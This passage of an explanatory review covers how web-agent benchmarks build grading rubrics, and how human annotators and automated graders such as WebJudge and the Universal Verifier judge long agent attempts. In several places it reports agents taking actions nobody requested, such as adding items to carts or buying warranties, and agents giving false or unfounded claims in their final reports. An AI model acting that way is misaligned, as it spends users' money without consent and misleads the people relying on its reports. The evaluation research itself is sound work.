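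However, counting a mistake only once can make a useless result look good. In the example, the agent scores 80% even though the traveller's hotel is in the wrong part of town. Rosset and colleagues therefore give each attempt two labels. The process label covers how well the agent acted, leaving out obstacles it couldn't control, and the outcome label covers whether the user got what they asked for. In Odysseys, cascading errors distort only the averaged score. They don't affect the perfect score, because one failed item is enough to fail the task.

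Early versions of the Universal Verifier wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in a single call to a language model. With the agent's attempt in its input, the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Rosset and colleagues now have the model write the rubric from the task alone. Odysseys also avoids this problem, since its rubrics existed before any agent tried the tasks.

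Some requirements should count only under certain conditions. One user wanted to know the cost of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates, or to be told if there were no flights. Rosset and colleagues make the seat price a conditional criterion, which counts only if a direct flight exists. In the attempt they show, flights did exist, and the agent earned 9 out of 9 points for searching and checking availability but only 1 out of 4 for the price, a total of 10 out of 13. If there had been no flights, the price criterion would have been dropped and the same search would have scored 9 out of 9. A fixed rubric would have given it 9 out of 13, penalizing the agent for not reporting a price that didn't exist.

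Jang and colleagues describe no conditional items, and they instruct their grader to fail an item if a website blocks the agent from completing it. They word some items to allow for uncertainty, such as the one about whether the pot comes in light green. But in the Tesla errand, for example, one item requires at least three trailers on Craigslist for under $10,000, and an agent would fail it on a day when only two were for sale.

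No list of rubric items written in advance can cover everything an agent might do wrong. One agent that Rosset and colleagues tested was asked to compare shipping options for a car part at Amazon and AutoZone, but it also put the part in a shopping cart. Their grader therefore checks each attempt separately for consequential actions that the user didn't request. The Odysseys grader would penalise adding the part to the cart only if a rubric item happened to cover it.

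### Arranging requirements as a tree

Some rubric requirements matter only if others are met, but a flat list treats them all as separate. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), by researchers from Ohio State University and Amazon, therefore arranges each rubric as a tree. Each task calls for a written answer with links to its sources. The 130 tasks and their grading scripts took at least 1,000 hours of human work, or nearly eight hours per task. At least two people had to try each task and approve it before it entered the benchmark.

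Each point in the tree is called a node. The nodes at the bottom, called leaves, are simple checks that score 1 or 0. Each higher node combines the scores of its children, the nodes directly below it, and the top node gives the score for the whole task. The average tree has 50 nodes, 34 of them leaves, and the largest has 603 nodes.

Children are either critical or non-critical, and a node's score follows three rules:

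- If any critical child scores less than 1, the node scores 0.
- If all critical children score 1, the node's score is the average of its non-critical children.
- If all critical children score 1 and there are no non-critical children, the node scores 1.

In one task, the user wants five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is a critical item, and each piece is a non-critical item. An agent that finds three suitable pieces within budget scores 3/5, or 60%, while one that finds all five but overspends scores 0. If the rubric were a flat list of six items, the overspending agent would score 5/6, or 83%.

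Critical nodes can only block credit, so an agent that stays within budget scores nothing unless it also finds some furniture. Each piece of furniture has its own critical checks, and a wardrobe, for example, gets no credit if it fails any of them. The developers allow partial credit only where a partial result would be useful to the user.

They also make some nodes sequential, so a failure at one child stops the scoring of those after it. If the task is to find a certain paper and then its first author's email address, an agent with the wrong paper gets no credit for the address. Rosset and colleagues would give that credit in their process label, because it measures how well the agent worked, while the tree measures how much of the answer is useful. The tree is closer to what matters to a shopper, but a developer who wants to know which skills an agent lacks will learn more from the process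 label.

Each task has its own grading script, which uses a language model in two ways. An "Extractor" pulls names, prices, web addresses and other details out of the agent's answer, and must leave a field blank if the answer doesn't contain that detail. A "Verifier" then checks the claims. If a claim has a source, the Verifier receives the text and screenshots of the cited page and judges whether the page supports the claim. The claim fails if the page is irrelevant or won't open. A correct price with no source usually fails too, because the developers make the source check critical wherever they can reasonably expect a link. They save copies of the cited pages before grading, so that a later price change doesn't count against the agent.

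Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, drafted the scripts and corrected them over several rounds. Annotators then inspected each script, tried it on answers from six AI systems, and often changed the instructions for the Extractor and Verifier.

The developers report that the finished judge is 99.03% accurate. To measure this, an evaluator who had not worked on the scripts checked 720 leaves from 30 answers, two for each of 15 tasks, and disagreed with the judge on 35. An experienced script developer reviewed those 35 cases and found that the evaluator had been wrong in 27. In another, the agent's sources contradicted each other. The judge was wrong in the remaining seven. In four of those, the evidence was in a collapsed section of a web page that the judge couldn't access.

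This figure may be somewhat too high. The second reviewer looked only at leaves where the evaluator and the judge disagreed, so any mistake they both made on the other 95.1% went unnoticed. The figure also measures accuracy on single leaves, not whole answers. Seven errors could have affected as many as seven of the 30 answers, and an error on a critical leaf can reduce a whole branch's score to zero.

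The method also limits what the tasks can include. The developers avoid subjective words such as "good", and they must be able to check each claim against a single web page. They would probably have rejected the outfit errand, because whether a dress is "dressy enough" is subjective.

### Who should write the rubric?

Spending eight hours on each task is practical for Mind2Web 2's 130 tasks, but not for the much larger collections that developers use to train agents. For *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write rubrics for nearly 300,000 tasks. At eight hours each, people would have needed more than two million hours to prepare that many.

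In *WebGym*, GPT-4o split each task into groups of facts for the grader to check. One example task in the supplement is to find the recommended daily amount of food for an adult British Shorthair cat. The rubric has five facts, but the agent has to find only the feeding amount. The other four repeat details from the request, such as the cat's age and target weight, though they may help a grader check that the agent chose the right settings on the website. Bai and colleagues also use the number of facts as the task's difficulty, so this task counts as medium difficulty even though the agent only has to look up one number.

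Bai and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics written by a model "can sometimes be overly strict", which made training slightly less efficient. Strictness can also be useful. One of their agents had to list the food groups that the Whole30 diet excludes and the diet's reason for excluding each one. It listed the groups but gave only general reasons. A grader given only the task description passed the answer. With the rubric, the grader checked the reasons separately and failed the answer, which matched the human verdict.

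Several studies have compared rubrics written by people with rubrics written by models, and the human ones usually do better. In *RubricBench* (2026), the grader DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% with no rubric and 57.8% with one it had written itself. Human-written rubrics added roughly another 26 points for graders of all sizes, including some of the strongest models at the time. Part of this advantage may arise because the people who write the rubrics care about similar things to the people whose judgements serve as the standard. In *RubricRAG* (2026), which covers health questions and research reports, models captured the general intent of human rubrics but missed their finer structure and the criteria that depend on clinical knowledge, which may help explain the gap. Showing a model examples from similar questions brought its rubrics closer to the human ones.

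*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) uses tasks closer to agent errands, though they involve office work. Three language models graded the same 92 attempts to turn a visual design into a working website. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.46 with rubrics written by a model and 0.60 with rubrics written by experienced engineers.

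This evidence for expert authors is weaker than it looks. The model wrote eight rubrics and the engineers wrote four, so the improvement may come partly from having fewer or broader things to judge. The kappa values also measure only how much the models agreed with one another. Their agreement with a human expert on individual attempts was close to chance, at 0.06 to 0.08. The expert judged the finished websites rather than filling in the engineers' rubrics, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, three graders can use a clear rubric to reach the same verdict and disagree with a person's judgement of the result.

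*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, suggests that human knowledge helps most as guidance on what to look for in each task. The benchmark started with broad quality dimensions and then split them into many detailed items, after which the model graders' scores matched human scores less well. Adding expert guidance for each task made the match better than at any earlier stage. In Odysseys, this kind of guidance would belong in the verification note. The weaker match after the split is also a reason not to fix the 60-fact baseball item by splitting it into 60 items.

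Which model writes the rubric seems to matter less. Rosset and colleagues tried six other models as graders, first with each model's own rubrics and then with rubrics written by GPT-5.2. Switching to the GPT-5.2 rubrics changed kappa for the outcome label by at most 0.07, and did not always raise it. The test covered only 140 attempts, so small differences could be noise.

Odysseys has a model draft the rubrics and researchers check them. This seems sensible for 200 tasks, but the Chromebook rubric lacks the tab requirement, which suggests that reviewers spot bad items more easily than missing ones. The best expert on a consumer errand may be the person who wants it done. Odysseys participants marked the page that showed their original task had succeeded, but Jang and colleagues don't describe asking them to write or review the rubrics for the longer errands.

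### Passing every item without helping the user

The Fresno yoga errand, which Opus 4.6 completed using the Wayback Machine, has five rubric items. The user was a beginner choosing between two studios, Coil Yoga and Tower Yoga. They wanted a detail from Coil's classes page and the next three classes at Tower, to see what would fit their week. They also asked the agent to leave Tower's schedule open as proof of the times if possible, find the most-viewed result in a YouTube search for a 50-minute yin yoga session, and make a recommendation.

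Both studios' websites returned a "403 Forbidden" error, so Opus 4.6 used archived pages from June 2024 instead. It passed all five items in 50 steps, but its recommendation relied on old information about both studios. The open tab did not show whether Tower's timetable had changed since June 2024.

The pass could be the fault of the item or of the grader. If the item only required three classes with their start times, even an old schedule would satisfy it. If it required upcoming classes, the grader overlooked the date. Checking the source, as Mind2Web 2 does, might not have helped, because the archived page does list the classes and Mind2Web 2 assumes that cited pages are truthful. The tree would need a separate check on the date.

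A better item would require the next three classes after the date of the run, and its verification note would rule out archived copies. A conditional item could apply when the studio's website won't load, requiring the agent to tell the user and give the date of any older copy it relies on. An agent that did this would deserve full marks for process under Rosset and colleagues' scheme, but its outcome label would still be a fail because the user would not know when the next class starts.

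## How do human annotators decide whether an item passed?

To check their automated grader, Jang and colleagues had people mark rubric items on 120 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. The annotators used a three-panel trajectory viewer, with the agent's actions on the left, screenshots and action details in the middle, and rubric items on the right. They stepped through each attempt, marked each item as pass or fail, and flagged ambiguous cases for discussion.

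Opus 4.6 averages 81 steps per task, so annotators may have to search nearly 10,000 screens to check 120 typical attempts. The evidence for one item may also be in several places. To check the price of the shoes in the outfit errand, an annotator would have to find the product page, read the price and compare it with the agent's summary. Annotators might also disagree about what counts as evidence. For GPT-5.4's blank shoe page, one might accept the source code, while another might fail the item because the shopper can't see the shoes. The human labels cover only Opus 4.6, so they don't show how annotators would judge this case.

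The paper thanks three people for taking part in annotation. It doesn't give their experience with web agents, their written instructions, the number of people who labelled each item, or how often they agreed. The instructions matter because the automated grader must fail any item that a CAPTCHA prevents the agent from completing. If the annotators followed a different rule, some of their disagreements with the grader were not mistakes by either side. The viewer also shows the agent's reasoning, which the grader's instructions don't list as an input.

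The number of items the annotators labelled is also unclear. Jang and colleagues report agreement over 1,225 items, the total for all 200 tasks, but 120 attempts with an average of 6.1 items each would yield only about 730. The researchers wrote themselves or chained together the same number of tasks, 120, so the human labels may leave out the 80 hard tasks that GPT-5.4 expanded from single journeys.

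If only one person labelled each item, nobody would have caught that person's mistakes, and a single wrong mark can change whether an attempt gets a perfect score. If an annotator marks 95% of items correctly, an attempt that passed all six of its items has a 0.95⁶ = 74% chance of receiving six correct marks, so the annotator would record about a quarter of perfect attempts as failures.

### What counts as evidence

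Jang and colleagues' annotators marked whether the agent satisfied each item during the trajectory. This is clear enough for most items, but less so when the agent later undoes what it did. For example, if the agent opened a dress page for a shopper at step 20 and closed it at step 60, the page was open during the trajectory but not when the shopper looked afterward.

Other benchmarks give more detail about their instructions. For *RealGUINoise* (2026), which tests agents on interfaces with realistic disturbances, four annotators first had to do each task themselves to check that it was feasible. They could then mark an attempt as a success only if it met every rubric criterion. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, ten graduate students marked each rubric item and cited the steps that supported their labels. In failed attempts, they also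 marked the step that caused the failure and the step, if any, where the agent first recognised it. Citing steps takes longer, but it lets a second person check a label without reading the whole attempt.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 1,019 human-labelled attempts for testing graders. An attempt fails if the agent did not obtain or verify its answer through the websites or programs it was using, even if the answer is correct. This stops an agent from passing on a lucky guess or on facts it remembers from training. A user might be happy with a correct answer from memory but would have no way of knowing it was correct.

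Annotators can also fill gaps in the evidence from memory. One annotator for Rosset and colleagues gave an agent too much credit for listing the services at several UPS pickup points. The services sounded normal for UPS, but none appeared in any screenshot.

In their guidance for the Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues allow an agent to draw a conclusion from what is missing from the screen if it has looked everywhere it needed to. For example, it can report that a business has no online booking if none of the business's pages shows a way to book. But it can't name the top ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions.

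### Two labels for one attempt

An annotator who sees an agent do everything right and then run into a login wall has to decide what a pass means. Rosset and colleagues avoid forcing one answer by collecting both a process label and an outcome label. The process label starts as a score:

process score = points earned on applicable items ÷ points available on applicable items

A conditional item is applicable only if its condition is met, so the window seat price is excluded when there is no direct flight. An agent that earns 3 of 4 points for finding a dress, 4 of 4 for the shoes and 2 of 2 for the shipping time has 9 of 10 points, a process score of 0.9. A score of at least 0.8 counts as a process pass.

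The process score doesn't penalize the agent for obstacles outside its control, which Rosset and colleagues group as follows:

- the site blocks the agent with a CAPTCHA, a login wall or a technical fault
- the product, business or service no longer exists
- the product is out of stock, or the restaurant has no table on the requested date
- no search result meets all the user's criteria

The agent loses points for avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product, reasoning badly, making up a result, ignoring a useful filter or giving up after one failed attempt.

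For the outcome label, the annotator asks whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The reason for a failure doesn't matter here.

The 0.8 threshold can also make the two labels differ, although Rosset and colleagues present obstacles as the only situation where they do. The agent that booked the conference traveller into the wrong neighbourhood would narrowly pass on process, even though it caused the problem itself. The choice of label can change a benchmark result considerably. When the Universal Verifier graded GPT-5's attempts on Online-Mind2Web, 64.9% passed on process and 48.6% on outcome.

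### Hard cases

The table applies Rosset and colleagues' rules to cases that often come up on shopping and booking errands.

| What happened | Process label | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA blocks the site, and the agent says so. | Pass | Fail |
| The product the user wanted to buy is sold out, and the agent says so. | Pass | Fail |
| The requested booking site is blocked, and the agent books through another. | Pass | Pass |
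| The agent reports a price of $5.95 as $6. | Pass, perhaps with a small deduction | Pass |
| The agent buys the right product and a warranty that the user didn't request. | Loses points | Fail |

When a CAPTCHA blocks the agent, the labels depend on what it does next. If it claims to have made the booking anyway, it fails on both labels. The annotator also judges whether it tried hard enough, because giving up too early is an avoidable mistake. Odysseys gives each item only one mark, which works like an outcome label when a site blocks the agent. Sun and colleagues discard attempts with persistent blocks before labeling, so their fails are meant to reflect the agent's own errors. Their labels therefore don't show how often real websites block agents.

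A sold-out product counts as an outcome failure only if the user wanted to buy it. If the user asked whether a dress was in stock, "no" is a complete answer and the agent passes on both labels. An agent that substitutes a similar dress without telling the user makes an avoidable mistake and fails on both.

A booking made through a site other than the one requested is harder to judge. In Rosset and colleagues' example, the user asks for a restaurant table through Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable. They assume the user doesn't mind which platform provides the table unless the request says otherwise. However, they list it as an error if the agent never tries the requested site or switches without saying so. The safest reading is that the agent should try Resy first and tell the user about the change. Even then, a user with Resy credit might object, and an annotator can't know about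 the credit.

Most people would accept $6 as an answer when the price is $5.95, but the rounding would matter if the user had asked which of two shops was cheaper and the other shop charged $5.99. An agent can also lose process points for small errors. In one attempt to buy face wash, the agent lost a point for writing "Caron" instead of "Cardon".

Adding the warranty is an outcome failure even though the user got the right product, because they also paid for something they didn't want. The process score falls more for a more serious side effect, but it may stay above the threshold. If the agent earned all 8 points in the original rubric but failed a 2-point item added for the warranty, its process score would be exactly 0.8.

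*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) labels side effects separately from success, so an attempt can count as a success and still carry a warning. This keeps more information than a single verdict, but someone who reads only the success rate will miss the side effects.

Whether an agent passes if it stops before payment also depends on the instructions. In one of Lù and colleagues' tasks, on a simulated shop, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, which counted as a failure because the user had asked for a purchase. Rosset and colleagues' face wash task also says "buy", but under its rubric the agent should reach the point of payment and stop there. An annotator who moved from one project to the other and kept the old rule would mislabel agents that stopped before paying.

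### How many people judge each attempt

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts on five benchmarks and had six experts label them, all of whom do research on web agents. For each attempt, an expert answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Did the actions achieve the goal?
- Did the agent take unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects?
- Did it repeat a series of actions without making progress?

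That makes 3,906 labels, none for separate rubric items. The experts saw the goal and, for every step, the agent's reasoning, its action and a screenshot with the relevant element marked. If the screenshots were not enough, they could open the website or a text description of the page's elements. Annotators of live-web attempts can't rely on opening the website, since it may have changed.

The experts discussed ambiguous cases until they reached a clear answer. To measure agreement, a second annotator labelled only GPT-4o's attempts on WebArena, and the two annotators gave the same success label 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues used 100 WebArena tasks, so this check covers at most about 8% of the collection. It does not directly measure how well annotators agree on the collection's live-web tasks, or on long tasks like those in Odysseys.

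Rosset and colleagues' collection, CUAVerifierBench, consists of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 of them for both process and outcome. Outside annotators, hired through the browser infrastructure company Browserbase, labelled another 106, taken from Online-Mind2Web. Each outside annotator first practised on ten attempts with known answers, and two people then judged each attempt. The outside labels are a better test of the Universal Verifier because in-house staff are more likely to share its designers' views about what should pass.

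*iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, has a protocol closer to that of Odysseys. Four people marked 1,094 rubric items on 128 attempts by Opus 4.6 and gave each attempt an overall verdict. Each person graded between 26 and 47 attempts, apparently with little or no overlap. The automated grader's agreement with individual annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.92 on whole tasks, but only from 0.67 to 0.72 on single items. One person may have been stricter about overall success or may have received harder attempts, and there is no way to tell which without two people grading the same attempts.

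In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students labelled each of 931 attempts by phone agents. The table below compares agreement between annotators in that study and in the others that measured it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports separate agreement figures for three agents, based on the 30% of attempts that a second person labelled.

| Study | What people judged | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
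|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Success | 89.3% | Not reported |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Success | 88.4% | Not reported |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Full completion | 89.2% to 98.6% | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Outcome | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Process | 72.8% | 0.45 |

The studies used different agents and tasks, so these figures don't show which annotators were most careful. The last two rows are easier to compare because the same people judged the same attempts. They agreed less about process than about outcome, probably because whether an agent's steps were reasonable is more subjective than whether the user got the result. When the annotators scored the rubric in points, their process scores differed by an average of 0.21, which is enough to put two people on opposite sides of the 0.8 threshold.

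### Seeing the grader's verdict first

The Browserbase annotators judged every attempt twice. In the first stage, they saw the task, the unscored rubric and the agent's attempt. In the second stage, they also saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed.

The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator described several cases, including two in which they had at first given an agent too much credit because its work looked methodical. In one, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. It set the filters correctly but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results. In the other, an agent found a list of neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn but never gave it to the user.

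Anyone can confirm these errors from the record, so the second set of labels is probably more accurate in such cases. But the annotators may also have deferred to the grader, since only one of the 34 changes went against its verdict. The two annotators' agreement with each other rose only from 79.6% to 82.5%, and their kappa fell slightly, to 0.53. If the grader had always pointed to something obvious, their labels should have converged more.

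Rosset and colleagues use the second-stage labels in their main comparison of graders on these attempts. The Universal Verifier's kappa with annotators was 0.39 before they saw its verdicts and 0.63 afterwards. The annotators never saw the rival graders' reasoning, so it could not influence their labels. A fairer design would show annotators the disputed screenshots without any verdict. Including some deliberately wrong verdicts would also show how often annotators go along with the grader.

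### From several opinions to one reference label

Researchers usually test a grader against a single reference label for each attempt. If one person supplies that label, that person's mistakes limit what the comparison can show. If two annotators each reach the correct verdict with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. The Browserbase annotators agreed 79.6% of the time, which would put *p* at about 0.88.

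Under these assumptions, a flawless grader would match only 88% of one annotator's labels. A grader that matched 92% would have to be repeating some of the annotator's mistakes. So once a grader agrees with a person about as often as two people agree with each other, higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean a better grader.

A majority vote raises this limit, since the majority of three such annotators would be right about 96% of the time. Rosset and colleagues get the same benefit with fewer votes by asking a third person only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. For process labels, they take the median of the annotators' scores, which for two people is the average. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 therefore give 0.75, which counts as a fail.

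The 96% figure depends on annotators making different mistakes, but the Browserbase results suggest that they often make the same mistake of passing an attempt that looks competent. If two annotators miss the cheaper Porsche and one notices it, a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Sun and colleagues therefore have three annotators judge each attempt and accept their verdict only if it is unanimous. If they disagree, two senior reviewers examine the attempt together and decide. One annotator who spots the cheaper car can thus change the result, though a mistake that all three make still gets through. The labelling and reviews took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each attempt in the final collection.

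Many teams, including Lù and colleagues, have annotators discuss an item until they agree on whether it passed. This lets one person point out what the others missed, but a confident colleague may win the argument without better evidence. The single label that results also makes doubtful cases look as certain as easy ones.

Keeping each annotator's original label solves that last problem. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise risky situations, three people labelled each sample without seeing any model's verdict. They were unanimous on 165 samples, split two to one on 67, and chose three different labels on 11. Reviewers settled the cases that remained unresolved and stored the final labels separately from the individual ones, so other researchers can check whether a grader's errors fall on the samples that also divided people. Sun and colleagues found that they often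 do. Their best grader's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 69.7% on a subset drawn mostly from attempts that had split their annotators.

Even a settled label depends on the standard used to judge the attempt. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' annotators had marked as successes, and rejected eight. In one rejected attempt, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but it opened a mattress listing with a screenshot from a phone. The expert reviewed only successes, so could not find any attempts that the original annotators had failed too harshly.

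## How does an automated grader read a hundred screenshots?

An automated grader works from the same material as a human annotator: the screenshots, the list of actions and sometimes the agent's closing message. An annotator can skim this record and go back to any step that looks doubtful. Most automated graders receive their evidence in a fixed set of requests, so their designers must decide in advance what each request contains.

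The verdict may depend on one screenshot in a hundred. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested automated graders on recordings of people doing long desktop tasks. In one 195-step recording, the person published changelog content that the instruction hadn't requested, and Claude Opus 4.7 still passed the attempt. In a 115-step recording, the instruction called for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, then did the recolouring and exporting as requested. The attempt therefore looks successful to anyone who doesn't compare the shape with the instruction.

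Lù and colleagues deliberately created such failures by pairing a recording of one task with the instruction for a slightly different one. As a check, they also showed the recordings to the model Qwen 3.6 27B without any instruction. It judged 98.9% of them successful, whether or not they matched the instruction they had been paired with. A job that looks finished is therefore very weak evidence that the agent did what it was asked.

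The agent's closing message may be false, so a grader can't rely on it in place of the screenshots. In one attempt that Xue and colleagues describe, the user asked for Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and the agent listed cars in Wisconsin and California. Such errors are common. On Online-Mind2Web tasks, the Universal Verifier from Rosset and colleagues counted an average of 0.9 false or unfounded claims per attempt by Fara-7B and 0.4 per attempt by GPT-5.

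The list of actions is more trustworthy but can be hard to interpret. For some agents it names the button or text box used, but for others it gives only the coordinates of each click. In the surgeon errand, GPT-5.4 encoded its table as a long string of characters, then had a script decode the string and paste the result into the spreadsheet. A grader could hardly check the ten surgeons from that string and would need a screenshot of the finished sheet. Jang and colleagues saw this encoding trick in eight runs.

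### WebVoyager: recent screenshots and the agent's answer

WebVoyager (He et al., 2024) uses a simple grader. GPT-4V receives the user's task, the agent's final answer and the last *k* screenshots, where *k* can be large enough to cover the whole attempt. It doesn't receive the list of actions. It explains its reasoning and then returns a verdict of success or failure.

Under the grader's instructions, an attempt fails if the agent misses any part of the task. If the final answer contradicts a screenshot, the grader must go by the screenshot, but it must accept anything in the answer that the screenshots neither confirm nor contradict.

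There was some reason to believe a WebVoyager agent's answer even if no screenshot showed it. The agent could read the text of PDF files, for example, so a correct answer might never have appeared on screen. Attempts were also limited to 15 steps, so the grader could look at every screenshot and catch many answers that contradicted them. He et al. found that the grader agreed more closely with human judgements when it was given more screenshots from each attempt.

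On a long errand, the same rule makes invented facts easy to miss. In the version that Rosset and colleagues describe, the grader keeps only the last 30 screenshots by default when there are too many. The outfit errand took 74 steps, so the grader would start at step 45. If the price of the dress appeared only at step 12, the agent could report a false price and no remaining screenshot would contradict it.

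### WebJudge: choosing the screenshots first

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to keep important early screenshots without sending every screenshot to the model at once. It works in three steps.

First, a language model reads the task and lists its key points, meaning the requirements the user stated explicitly. It turns words such as "cheapest" or "newest" into a requirement to sort or filter the results.

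Next, the model describes each screenshot in a separate request and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps every screenshot rated 3 or higher.

Finally, the model receives the task, the key points, the full list of actions and the selected screenshots, with the reasons for selecting them. It then gives one verdict for the whole attempt.

WebJudge doesn't read the agent's reasoning or final answer, partly because some agents don't provide them. This protects it from false reports like the one about the cars, but it also can't check a report that the user asked for. An agent could find the dress, the shoes and the shipping time, write no summary, and still pass. This matters less for the many Online-Mind2Web tasks that end on a particular page, such as a list of used cars sorted by price.

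The selection step can also discard evidence of side effects. It rates screenshots by their relevance to the key points, and a page where the agent adds an unwanted warranty may have little to do with any of them. If that screenshot is dropped, the final step can detect the warranty only from the list of actions.

The final step has strict rules about filters. If the user wants products under $50 and the agent filters for products under $25, the attempt fails, even though every product on the page is cheap enough. Typing all the requirements into a search box doesn't count as filtering, because a search can return results that don't meet them. But an agent can pass if it searches correctly and finds nothing, and it doesn't need a filter if the page already shows every available item.

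These rules make sense when the user wants a full list, since the $25 filter would hide everything between $25 and $50. They are harsh on an agent whose user only wanted one suitable product. Xue and colleagues also wrote a general version of the instructions for other benchmarks. It leaves out both exceptions and adds a rule that an agent fails if it repeats a series of actions without making progress.

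### Odysseys: one item at a time

Jang and colleagues keep all the screenshots and narrow the question instead. Their grader sends a separate request for each rubric item. Each request contains:

- the user's task, for context only
- one rubric item, with its requirement, verification note and weight
- the full list of actions, with one line per step
- every screenshot, in chronological order

The grading model is a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It writes out its reasoning, citing specific steps and screenshots, and then outputs "success" or "failure".

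The model must judge one item at a time and fail any item that a CAPTCHA or an access error blocked. Its other main rules are to base its judgement only on what the screenshots and actions show, and to count a filter, sort order or form only if the agent applied it and the results visibly changed.

Suppose a user wants two-bedroom apartments under $4,800 a month. An agent that enters the price limit but leaves before the list updates would fail the rubric item, because no screenshot shows the filter working. WebJudge has much the same rule, but the Odysseys instructions don't require the limits to match the user's exactly, so any such requirement has to come from the rubric item.

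The instructions don't mention the agent's closing message, although many items ask for a summary or a recommendation. The message presumably reaches the grader as part of the list of actions. The instructions also don't specify whether a claim in that message is enough to pass an item when no screenshot supports it. The Qwen agents often stopped without writing a summary, so Jang and colleagues had to ask them for one after each run.

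*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* describes a later grader for desktop agents that uses very similar wording and covers more of these cases. The grader has separate rules for claims that appear only in the final message and for work that a later step undid. It treats the record of messages, actions and tool outputs as primary evidence and screenshots as secondary. That order suits agents that often work through code, because the results may never appear on screen.

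Sending every screenshot guarantees that the grader receives the price at step 12, but the grader still has to find it among a hundred images. Rosset and colleagues argue that this kind of search becomes less reliable as attempts get longer. The verification note helps by specifying what to look for.

Judging each item in a separate request creates another problem, because the grader never checks whether the results fit together. An agent might look at two green dresses and then choose shoes that match only the second. The grader could pass the dress item because of the first dress and the shoe item because of the second, even if the agent never found a suitable dress with matching shoes. A rubric can prevent this by requiring the shoes to match the dress in the final summary.

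### The Universal Verifier: evidence for each criterion

Rosset and colleagues narrow both the question and the evidence. The Universal Verifier, which they ran mainly on GPT-5.2, receives the task, the actions, the screenshots and the final answer. It works through these steps:

1. Write a rubric from the task alone, and check whether any criteria depend on one another.
2. Score the rubric using the record of the agent's actions, without screenshots.
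3. Rate every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
4. Select the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
5. Examine the selected screenshots and write down the evidence they contain.
6. Decide which conditional criteria apply, and check the rubric's assumptions against the evidence.
7. Score the whole rubric again, using the evidence from the screenshots.
8. Look for consequential actions that the user didn't request, and deduct points for them.
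9. Decide separately whether the user got what they asked for.

Step 8 completes the process score and step 9 gives the outcome label. The verifier then writes a diagnosis that places each error in one of seven categories and identifies the step where it happened.

The table below shows how steps 3 and 4 might work for the outfit errand, with three criteria and five screenshots. The grader keeps at most two screenshots for each criterion. The ratings are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

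| Screenshot | Green dress from Theory | Matching shoes in size 9.5 | Custom shirts: minimum order and shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search results for green dresses | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Product page for one dress | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Product page for the shoes | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 4. Dress and shoes side by side, with the dress price cut off | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 5. ooShirts page on orders and shipping | 0 | 0 | 10 |

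For the dress, the grader first picks screenshot 2. Screenshots 1 and 4 tie for second place, and it picks 4 because later screenshots are more likely to show the current state. For the shoes, it picks screenshots 3 and 4.

Once a criterion has a screenshot rated above 7, the grader can ignore earlier ones rated below 5. For the shirts, this rules out the first four screenshots and leaves only screenshot 5.

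The grader has now selected five criterion-screenshot pairs, but they include only four different screenshots. It examines screenshot 4 for both the dress and the shoes in one request, so step 5 takes four requests.

Rosset and colleagues show a real table of this kind for an agent that had to find the men's face wash that a magazine rated best and buy it on Amazon. The high ratings form a rough staircase because most agents work through a task in order. Early screenshots show the magazine's recommendation and later ones the purchase.

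The selection can still leave out an important screenshot. In the outfit example, the grader dropped the search results. If the shopper had asked for the cheapest green dress, those results might have been the only evidence that the agent overlooked a cheaper one. Rosset and colleagues want no relevant screenshot to go unnoticed, but the grader keeps a screenshot only if the model rates it highly enough. Keeping more screenshots reduces the risk, and their cost example allows up to five per criterion.

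#### Why the rubric is scored twice

The first scoring, in step 2, shows what the agent's own record supports. Rosset and colleagues added it because a model that can see the screenshots may use them to fill gaps in what the agent did or reported. If the two scorings disagree, the grader checks more closely for a false claim.

In one attempt, the user wanted to know about an AI model that writes captions for images. The agent opened the research paper and reported an improvement of 6.2% on a standard measure of caption quality, but the figure in the paper's abstract is 2.8%. A grader that checked only whether the agent had found the paper would have passed it.

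When the screenshots contradict the agent, the grader treats the screenshots as correct. It also penalises claims without evidence, such as a price that appears in no screenshot. WebVoyager's rule is the opposite and accepts claims that the screenshots don't show. However, the agent doesn't have to state everything. If the user wanted a female cardiologist and the photos show that the agent found women, the agent can pass without mentioning their sex.

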